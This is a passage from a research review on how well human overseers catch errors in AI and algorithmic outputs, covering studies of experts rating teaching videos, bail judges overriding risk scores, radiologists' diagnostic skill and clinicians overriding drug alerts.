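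In *EduPanel*, 12 experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught larger errors more often. The researchers had changed 26 of the ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that any ratings had been changed. The experts caught 29% of the seeded errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A four-point error replaces the best possible rating with the worst, or the reverse, and the experts still missed it in almost half of their judgements.

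Experts can also share a gap in their knowledge. One video, on cell division, placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video on their own. One of them commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An overseer with the same gap could easily overrule the AI when it was right.

Bias is harder still to spot, because it may only become visible across many cases, and a reviewer who sees one plausible recommendation at a time has little chance of noticing it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI systems that favoured candidates by race. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when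 they chose without recommendations, but when the system was severely biased, their choices matched its picks around 90% of the time. Those matches were not necessarily all errors, since a biased system can still pick a good candidate.

### Are sceptics better overseers?

Some people may catch more errors because they expect to find them. *Bias in the Loop* measured attitudes to AI and automation with a six-question survey, given a week before the task so that the questions would not influence the checking. The more favourable people's attitudes were, the more wrong figures they left uncorrected. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Fewer than half of the annotators took the survey, and researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference.

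The sceptics' higher accuracy may also reflect how often the AI was wrong more than their ability to spot errors. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so an annotator who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything would have scored 43%. If only one suggestion in 20 had been wrong, the same two annotators would have scored 5% and 95%. The sceptics changed more of the correct figures too, as people with a lower threshold for rejecting suggestions would. A team with a more accurate AI could therefore get worse decisions if it chose sceptical overseers because of this result.

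The first three suggestions were all right for half of the annotators and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the remaining seven. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference either. The annotators may have brought a fixed view of AI with them, or they may have judged each table afresh, as a good overseer should. They got no feedback, so those who saw three wrong suggestions may not have realised they were wrong.

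### Noticing an error without correcting it

*EduPanel* concludes that overseers who notice an AI error may not act on it. Experts first rated each video on their own. They then saw the AI's rating, recorded how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. They agreed clearly more with correct ratings, averaging 3.85 out of 5, than with seeded errors, averaging 2.73. But they revised their own scores almost equally often, 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% when its rating was a seeded error.

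It would be unfair to call this a failure to correct, because the experts were revising their own scores, not the AI's. An expert who thought the AI had misjudged a video had good reason to leave her own score unchanged. The experts' sensitivity was about 1.1 when measured by their agreement scores, but an analyst who had only their revisions and counted those as catches would estimate it at about 0.15, barely better than guessing. A workflow that records only final scores would therefore lose much of what the experts noticed.

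Some people also don't use the correction tools they are given. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used models that first detect features and then base an answer on them. A dermatologist could correct a feature, such as whether a patch of skin was scaly, and the model would update its diagnosis. The model was wrong about three of the ten images, yet five of the 12 experts never changed a feature. They could still reject the diagnosis, so they may have noticed the errors.

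In the same study, 52 people could correct what a model had detected in a game of blackjack, and 23 of them did. They made 65% of their changes to a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened and 35% to an accurate one. But many of the changes were experiments to see how the model's advice would change, and being able to correct features did not significantly improve accuracy.

### The work of checking

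Redoing the whole task and comparing the answers is a reliable way to find errors, and people seem to do it without being asked. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started to grade every answer themselves. One had "reverted to old habits of grading exams" despite knowing that the job was to oversee the AI.

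Regrading is a working habit rather than a correction habit. It gives overseers their own judgement to compare with the AI's, much as the hotline workers had. But participants found that they could not get through the answers this way and that the AI had saved them no effort.

The workshop participants then looked for ways to check only some of the answers. Some would focus on grades of zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others would focus on students who had just failed, or on the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade. These choices determine which errors graders can find. A grader who reviews only students who just failed will find marks that are too low but none that are too high. One participant was happy with that, because "too many points do not hurt the student". A log would show this person habitually raising marks, even if every correction was justified.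 The workshops did not measure whether anyone's corrections were right, so they can't show which way of checking works best.

Annotators in *Bias in the Loop* also corrected less when they had to make the small extra effort of typing in the right figure. Their accuracy rose slightly, but the gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between annotators, so the extra work changed how much people corrected more than how well. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that one group could flag errors and another fix them. A group in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues had the same idea when designing its own screen for checking grades.

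Interfaces can also make it very easy to agree. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates are likely to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff see the system's assessment first, then click one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They don't have to form their own view before they click. They agree with the system 96.8% of the time, yet the same paper reports that only 18% of its positive predictions prove correct.

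### Information, effort and visibility

The four studies with the most direct evidence differ in what overseers could check an output against and in what a correction cost them.

| Study | Evidence available to overseers | Work needed to correct | Response to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the family's records | Supervisor's approval for mandatory cases | Investigated almost 60% of underestimated cases, around 30% of others |
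| Sele and Chugunova | The same nine facts as the model | A new number | Adjusted 60% of large errors, 64% of smaller ones |
| *Bias in the Loop* | The original table | A click, or a click and the right figure | Caught 82% of misspelt figures, 31% of broken rules |
| *EduPanel* | The video and their own earlier rating | A low agreement score | Caught 44% of seeded errors, with 10% false alarms |

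The studies differ most in whether overseers had evidence that could show an output was wrong. The hotline workers had the call and the family's records. The annotators had the original table and the teaching experts had the video, so they could check the AI's output against the material it was supposed to come from. Sele and Chugunova's participants had only nine facts about a student, which could not reveal the actual test result, and they were the only overseers who changed the worst outputs less often than other outputs. But they also differed from the hotline workers in training, task and stakes, and none of the studies gave extra evidence to some overseers but not others.

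The evidence that visibility matters is stronger, because the same annotators who caught most of the misspelt figures missed most of the broken rules. A randomised comparison tested the effect of effort, but it involved online workers who had to type in a single number. Having to ask a supervisor for permission may deter people much more.

It is also unclear how much people benefit from information they have not learned to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this question about call workers who joined the hotline after the tool arrived. These workers would have the same records as longer-serving colleagues but no experience of deciding without a score. Comparing how the two groups handled wrong scores would help separate the effect of having the records from the effect of practice in reading them.

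## Can overseers be graded when only some outcomes are seen?

Most overseers work on cases in which nobody has planted an error, so the only reference answer is what happens afterwards, and in bail courts even that is often missing. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he returns for his hearing and whether the police arrest him again, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the name for this problem, "selective labels", to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and adds that the problem arises well beyond criminal justice, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

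When a judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm recommended detaining, the defendant's later conduct shows whether she was right. The opposite override is much harder to grade, because no one sees what a detained defendant would have done if released.

The outcomes of released defendants can be a poor guide to how similar detained defendants would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the judge may have seen something that the records omit, such as a threat that led her to detain a man whose record matches those of people she released. Analysts can avoid this problem by calculating results under both the best and the worst assumptions about everyone in detention, but the resulting range is almost useless. When Angelova and colleagues tried this on their bail data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm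 could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

The data come from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States and cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for things like age, past convictions and current charges, and recommends detention for the riskiest 16% or so. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Under the law, judges should release most defendants and consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

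Judges differ in how much risk they accept. In this city, their release rates ran from just above 70% to over 95%. A judge who releases fewer people can end up with less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm when it releases the same share of people as that judge.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose 100 defendants are sorted by risk score into five groups of 20. If all of them were released, the number who would commit misconduct in each group, from the lowest risk to the highest, would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm recommends releasing the four lowest-risk groups, in which 10 of the 80 people (12.5%) would commit misconduct. Three judges each release only 60 people. Each detains the highest-risk group, as the algorithm recommends, and 20 people it would have released.

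| | Whom she detains against the recommendation | Misconduct among her 60 | Misconduct among the 60 lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | The 20 with the highest remaining scores | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Judge D | 20 people who would all have behaved | 10 (16.7%) | 6 (10%) |
| Judge E | 20 people, 6 of whom would have committed misconduct | 4 (6.7%) | 6 (10%) |

Judges C, D and E have the same release rate and the same override rate. Judge C's misconduct rate is 10%, compared with the algorithm's 12.5%, only because she is stricter. She follows the algorithm's ranking exactly, so her advantage disappears when it also releases 60 people. Judge E still does better than the algorithm when both release 60, so she must be ranking defendants more accurately. Judge D does worse than releasing 60 people at random, which would give a misconduct rate of 16% on average.

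The comparison serves the same purpose as separating sensitivity from threshold in signal detection, but it requires only the misconduct rate among released defendants and an estimate of how the algorithm would have performed.

### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

That estimate is hard to make because the judge will have detained some of the 60 people with the lowest scores. Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the court's shift system. The court never closes and judges rotate through its shifts, so people arrested at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge's cases therefore carry about the same average risk. If one judge released everybody below a certain score, we could measure that group's average risk from her cases and use the same figure for every other judge.

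Where no judge releases the whole group, the researchers extrapolate. They plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among the people she released, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, the line gives 14% for the whole group. They repeat this for many score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges use.

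The published version of the study, from 2025, reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. Angelova and colleagues stress that the other 10% beat the algorithm. Their 2023 working paper estimates that 69% of judges did worse than random release, and that overriding raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

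These shares allow for chance variation, but most individual judges heard too few cases to be graded reliably with this method. Still, the differences between judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's were, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

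### Good and bad judges with similar overrides

Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with the rest, whom they call high-skill. Nobody could have told the two groups apart from the override log, because they overrode at similar rates, at similar points on the risk scale and for similar-looking defendants. Both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release defendants who were on probation or parole than others with the same score. Years of experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

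The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information the algorithm also had. This let them estimate how the judges would have done if they had always followed their usual pattern. Both groups' patterns did slightly worse than the algorithm, which suggests a modest shared bias. But low-skill judges did worse than their usual pattern, while high-skill judges did better than theirs.

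Most of the harm from low-skill judges' overrides appears to have come from inconsistency rather than from a simple habit, such as always detaining people on probation. These judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm. How they usually used the algorithm's inputs explained 0.7 points of this increase, or 1.0 point when the model also included other facts from the defendant's report, such as homelessness. The remaining 2.5 points or so came from decisions that departed from their predictable pattern.

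The unexplained part may not all be occasion noise, though, because a judge may react consistently to something nobody recorded. Sorting judges by their results also guarantees a gap between the groups. Since both groups used the recorded information in the same way, that gap had to appear in what the model could not predict.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes seemingly contrary findings that simple decision trees with only a few cues can model bail decisions accurately, which suggests that judges use rules of thumb rather than deciding at random. The two results are compatible because a model can predict most decisions correctly without explaining much of the variation among them. In the mid-Atlantic city, a model that predicted release for everyone would have been right 83% of the time, yet the algorithm's inputs explained only about a fifth of the variation in judges'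 decisions.

### Private information and striking cases

If the two groups used the algorithm's inputs similarly, they probably differed in how they used other information. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release defendants with aggravating risk factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges put less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

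High-skill judges also attached different conditions to release. Among defendants with the same score, they were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of the high-skill judges' apparent skill may come from the conditions they set rather than from better choices about whom to release.

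Private information can also be memorable but barely informative. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had heard a case in which an unrelated defendant, already on pretrial release, was newly charged with homicide or another serious violent crime. Such cases are rare, and a different judge had usually released the defendant, so they give a judge very little information about the next defendant. Yet the judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts.

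The drop came from low-skill judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 points, while that of high-skill judges rose by 0.2. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that the drop for low-skill judges was largest two shifts after the case, at about 12 points. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. The rate for all judges had returned to normal by the fourth shift.

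This looks like occasion noise, since the same defendant would have had a better chance of release a few shifts earlier. The evidence for an overall drop is strong, but the difference between the two groups is less certain, because each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points and a gap of 5.8 points is only barely consistent with chance. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed after the striking case, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit from the extra caution.

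### How much depends on the extrapolation?

The results are sensitive to the missing outcomes, as a rough calculation shows. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The straight line implies a rate of 14.7% if everyone had been released. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges would have detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and a change of that size would lower the 9% to about 3% or raise it to about 15%. At 15%, the detained defendants would have been almost as risky as the released ones.

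The claim that most judges did worse than random is therefore fairly uncertain, because its standard error of 14 points makes any share from about 41% to 97% plausible. The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable. Angelova and colleagues repeated it by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assuming the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The city's algorithm was a simple points system, and the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated one.

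### What if judges have other aims?

The method would also give misleading results if judges had goals other than low misconduct. Judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Low-skill judges also didn't seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have smaller racial disparities.

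Exceptions for particular people are harder to rule out. A judge might knowingly release a high-risk mother because her children have nobody else to look after them. The law in this city does not allow that reason, so the judge would be failing at the legal task, but not necessarily misjudging the risk. The researchers checked for such preferences by grading judges separately on defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. This makes a preference for one of those groups an unlikely explanation, but the check would not detect mercy based on facts missing from the data.

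Whether the legal task is the right standard is a separate question. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* argues that accuracy may not be the most important goal of a judicial system, and that people may value individual judgement for moral reasons and for its legitimacy. On that view, somewhat higher misconduct could be acceptable if it preserves human discretion. But it is difficult to defend a judge on those grounds if her decisions depend on an unrelated crime she heard about the day before.

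Judges also have their own interests to protect. Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the idea that a recommendation shields a judge from blame if things go wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Fixing the release rate deals with judges who become stricter towards everyone for such reasons, but not with those who become stricter only towards defendants who might end up in the news.

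### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced less favourable results for algorithms. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. In a random selection of them, the judge saw a risk assessment with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit.

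Randomisation is another way to deal with the missing outcomes, because the share of people who would behave if released without a deposit should be the same with and without the assessment. Suppose the judge releases three more of these people per 100 cases when she has the assessment. She must then be imposing needless cash bail on three fewer, even though nobody can identify them. An analyst can therefore estimate the change in both kinds of mistake without knowing the total number of either.

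Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have been worse, mainly because it would have led to more needless cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results as an illustration of their method.

The Wisconsin results and those of Angelova and colleagues do not directly contradict each other, because the two studies make different comparisons. The Wisconsin algorithm tended to be harsher than the judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated it without adjusting for that. It could have done worse than the judge because its threshold was in the wrong place, even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues remove the difference in harshness. A court deciding whether to follow an algorithm's recommendations as they stand needs the Wisconsin kind of comparison, while a court that can reset the threshold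 needs the kind Angelova and colleagues make.

### Separating skill from preference in X-ray readings

Medicine has a counterpart to the bail problem. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, often no one can tell later whether the patient had it. If she sends home a patient with pneumonia, the illness usually becomes apparent. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used this difference to study radiologists who read chest X-rays without AI in the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. Their main sample has about 4.7 million cases and 3,199 radiologists. A miss meant that a patient left without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

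Patients generally go to whichever radiologist is available, so each radiologist should see about the same share of true pneumonia. This makes it possible to compare their false alarms, even though nobody can observe them. A radiologist's false alarms are her diagnoses minus the true cases she caught, and the true cases she caught are all the true cases minus her misses. When two radiologists see the same number of true cases, that number cancels out:

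extra false alarms = extra diagnoses + extra misses

Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients. The first diagnoses 100 and misses five cases, while the second diagnoses 120 and misses 10. The second made 20 more diagnoses but caught five fewer real cases, so he also has 25 more false alarms. No way of weighing the two mistakes can explain why he did worse on both, so he must be less skilled. If he had diagnosed 120 and missed only two, he would have had 17 more false alarms but three fewer misses. He might then be just as skilled but more worried about missing a case.

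Chan and colleagues found that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. The relationship was even stronger in the 44 hospital groups where patient assignment looked closest to random. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

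Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which radiologists differ in both skill and preference, then removed one difference at a time to find out how much each contributed.

| Difference removed | Fall in variation in diagnosis rates | Fall in variation in miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 39% | 78% |
| Preference | 29% | No significant change |

In this model, "preference" covers every departure from the best threshold for a radiologist's level of skill, including departures caused by overconfidence. A radiologist who overestimates her skill at reading X-rays will set the wrong threshold, and her readings will look the same as those of someone who cares less about missed cases.

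### Why a less skilled reader may diagnose more

The model suggests that the average radiologist treats a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. By the threshold rule for corrections, she should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1 / (1 + 6.7), or about 13%.

Suppose two readers see the same 100 patients, five of whom have pneumonia. They care equally about their patients, and both diagnose pneumonia when its chance is above 13%. One is a perfect reader and diagnoses only the five who are ill. The other is less skilled and can only sort the patients into 75 who look clear, one of whom is ill, and 25 who look doubtful, four of whom are ill. Each doubtful patient has a 16% chance of pneumonia, so she diagnoses all 25. She makes five times as many diagnoses as the perfect reader and still misses one case.

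Chan and colleagues express the best threshold for a radiologist as

t = [v − √(1 − α²) × z(β / (1 + β))] / α

Here α is her skill, the correlation between her impression of the X-ray and the patient's true condition, and β is how many times worse a miss is than an unnecessary diagnosis. A patient has pneumonia if the true condition is more severe than v, and z is the function from the sensitivity formula. She diagnoses pneumonia when her impression is above t. If 5.1% of patients have pneumonia and β is 6.71, as the model estimates, a radiologist at the 90th percentile of skill (α = 0.93) should diagnose pneumonia in about 9.5% of patients, and one at the 10th percentile (α = 0.76) in about 11.8%.

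So a stable habit of diagnosing more can be a sensible response to low skill. The same reasoning applies to an overseer who rejects many of an AI's outputs because she has trouble telling which are wrong and a missed error could do serious harm. But low skill does not always lead to more intervention. A reader who could see nothing in the X-rays would give every patient a 5% chance of pneumonia, which is below the 13% threshold, and would diagnose nobody. The bail judges also showed no link between skill and release rates, since the high-skill judges were spread evenly across the range.

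This matters for any attempt to make people's decisions more uniform. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, imposing a single threshold on all radiologists made outcomes worse than leaving them alone, because it reduced unnecessary diagnoses but increased missed diagnoses, which are more serious. Giving each radiologist the best threshold for her skill helped only a little. In *Missed diagnoses*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Gentzkow said that withholding treatments and tests often takes a lot of skill.

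Improving skill helped much more in the simulations. Pooling the readings of two randomly paired radiologists closed 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. Chan and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit because it assumes the two make independent errors. The most skilled radiologists tended to be older, read more chest X-rays and spend longer on each report, which suggests that practice and effort both matter.

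## Do clinicians override the alerts that are wrong?

Chan and colleagues studied radiologists who had no computer advice to accept or reject, but doctors who prescribe drugs get a lot of it. Most of it comes as alerts, which are messages that software generates when, for example, a new prescription breaks a rule about drug interactions. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and proceed.

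Here the alert is the output under review, so overriding an irrelevant alert is a justified correction and overriding an important one is an overcorrection. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists several good reasons for an override, such as a duplicate message or a known exception, and notes that an override is not in itself a sign of inattention.

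Neither a high override rate nor a high share of appropriate overrides shows how carefully a doctor judges alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts matter. A perfect doctor would override the other 900, a rate of 90%. A doctor who overrode 900 alerts at random would dismiss about 90 of the 100 that matter, but about 810 of her overrides, or 90%, would still be appropriate.

### How many overrides are appropriate?

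Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts in prescribing software. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and the researchers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate was at least 63% for drug allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

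Some of this spread probably arises because each research team developed its own judging criteria. Reviewers within a team nearly always agreed with each other, but they were applying the same criteria.

"Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert, so whether an override is appropriate can also depend on whether they follow through. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overridden interaction alerts from the 62 prescribers in their sample who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the overrides (68%) appropriate. In 121 of those 338 cases the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed the monitoring in only 43. Counting every kind of promised or required action, prescribers followed through in 214 of the 338 cases. If an override is appropriate only when the follow-up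 happens, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%.

### Frequent overriders of kidney alerts

The 29% at the bottom of Poly and colleagues' range comes from the same group of Boston-area clinics in the same three years. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. The software showed 4,120 of these alerts to 584 prescribers, who overrode 3,221 (78%).

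Forty prescribers received almost half of the alerts. They had more than 20 alerts each and overrode 90.5% of them. The 25 who overrode most often had a rate of 95%, and the other 15 had a rate of 79%. The remaining 544 prescribers averaged only 70%, which brings the overall rate below that of either subgroup.

Cho and colleagues reviewed 289 overrides from the busier prescribers and judged 85 appropriate. The appropriate share was 28% for the 25 frequent overriders and 32% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

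Nobody reviewed the alerts that prescribers accepted, but the frequent overriders accepted so few that they must have overridden most of the relevant alerts as well as most of the irrelevant ones. Out of every 100 alerts, they overrode about 27 appropriately and 68 inappropriately, and accepted five. If all five accepted alerts were relevant, they overrode 68 of the 73 relevant alerts (93%) and all 27 irrelevant ones. If all five were irrelevant, they overrode 27 of the 32 irrelevant alerts (84%) and all 68 relevant ones.

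More than two-thirds of these 25 people were also among the most frequent overriders of other alerts, such as those about allergies and drug interactions. This looks like a correction habit, although a heavy workload or an unusual mix of patients could also explain why the same prescribers often override different types of alerts.

In the 250 overrides that Cho and colleagues broke down by reason, prescribers most often said that the patient had tolerated the drug before. They gave this reason 180 times, and the reviewers judged 58 of those overrides appropriate. Past tolerance can be useful evidence, but it is less reassuring if the patient's kidney function has since worsened.

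Clinicians seem to follow a similar rule of thumb in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025). It covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians paid some attention to risk, overriding 30% of alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown and 39% for those whose breakdown was less impaired. But they overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 4% for everyone else.

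### A catheter alert that kept coming back

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also dismiss the rare alert that matters. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this process in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*. In March 2017, a hospital campus in Singapore introduced an alert for patients whose urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, which puts them at risk of infection. No physician there had seen the alert before, so its log recorded every response from the start.

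The alert appeared whenever a physician opened the patient's record. She could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert until the next time she opened the record. By December 2018, 1,152 physicians had seen 66,049 alerts and dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which is hardly enough time to read the text. Average response time fell from 5.9 seconds for a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds for her 60th.

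Wang and colleagues calculated each physician's "habit strength", H, with a formula from research on learning:

H(t+1) = H(t) + r × [D(t) − H(t)]

D(t) is 1 if the physician dismisses alert t and 0 if she acts on it. The learning rate, r, sets how far each response moves H, and Wang and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every physician starts with H at 0. With r at 0.1, a physician who dismisses two alerts and acts on the third goes through these steps:

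- First dismissal: 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1
- Second dismissal: 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19
- Action on the third alert: 0.19 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.19) = 0.171

When a physician's habit strength was one standard deviation higher, her odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. The analysis compared each physician with herself over time, so fixed differences between physicians can't explain this result. The pattern held at every rank from intern to specialist.

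It is much less clear that the formula measures a habit. H is a weighted average of past dismissals, so the finding is essentially that physicians who have recently dismissed many alerts tend to dismiss the next one. Wang and colleagues got similar results using plain past dismissal rates. H will rise whenever a physician keeps dismissing alerts for a while, even if the physician has a good reason to dismiss them.

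One such reason was the design of the alert, which physicians received an average of about eight times per patient. A physician might open a record seven times to check blood results, dismissing the alert each time, and deal with the catheter on the eighth. She would have dismissed 87.5% of her alerts, close to the hospital average, but may not have neglected the patient. Her quick clicks wouldn't show neglect either, since she would already know what the alert contained.

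Wang and colleagues also had no reference answer, because nobody judged whether a catheter should have come out. Their study is good evidence that physicians dismissed alerts without reading them, but it can't show how many of those dismissals were mistakes.

Physicians still seem to have differed widely in how often they dismissed alerts. Differences between them accounted for 71.6% of the variance in dismissals that remained after the model had accounted for habit strength, the patient, the ward and other measured factors. This is an intraclass correlation of 0.716, grouped by physician instead of by output. If the measured factors explained half of all the variance, for example, physicians would account for only about 36% of the total. Some of the differences between physicians may also reflect their jobs, since a specialist who leaves catheters to junior colleagues could sensibly dismiss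 every alert.

Differences between physicians accounted for only 16.4% of the unexplained variance in response times. Clicking quickly was apparently more a common habit among physicians than an individual one.

### Diagnostic AI compared with alerts

An alert usually appears after the clinician has chosen what to do, and overriding it lets her carry on. A diagnostic AI produces its assessment while she is still examining the image or case, so she can check it against the same evidence, though agreeing may be easier. Most drug alerts come from fixed rules that fire whenever the same conditions occur, while a diagnostic system assesses each case separately and can miss a disease as well as raise a false alarm. Researchers can often compare its outputs, including those that clinicians accepted, with a biopsy or a later diagnosis.

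*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 fictional cases each, which included 11 wrong AI recommendations. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) recorded clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's answer.

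| Study | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, 25 frequent overriders | 84–100% | 93–100% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 50% | 16% |
| Sossavi and colleagues, AI and human first reads combined | 48% | 5% |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis*, initial disagreements only | At least 67% | At most 16% |

In all three studies of diagnostic advice, clinicians rejected wrong outputs much more often than right ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of earlier research, also found that users agreed less often with wrong advice. Clinicians' sensitivity to errors was about 1.0 in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment and 1.6 in Sossavi and colleagues', so they could clearly tell wrong outputs from right ones, but they still accepted about half of the wrong ones.

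In the ear study, clinicians rejected the AI's answer 104 times and reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of those cases. This doesn't necessarily mean they were bad at spotting errors. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, so rejecting even a small share of its correct answers produced many mistaken rejections. If the AI was right in most of the other 71 cases, the clinicians would have done better by accepting all of its advice, even if they could tell good advice from bad.

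A physician may make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who never saw the AI's suggestions made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, and much of what looks like automation bias here may be due to cases that are hard for both physicians and the AI.

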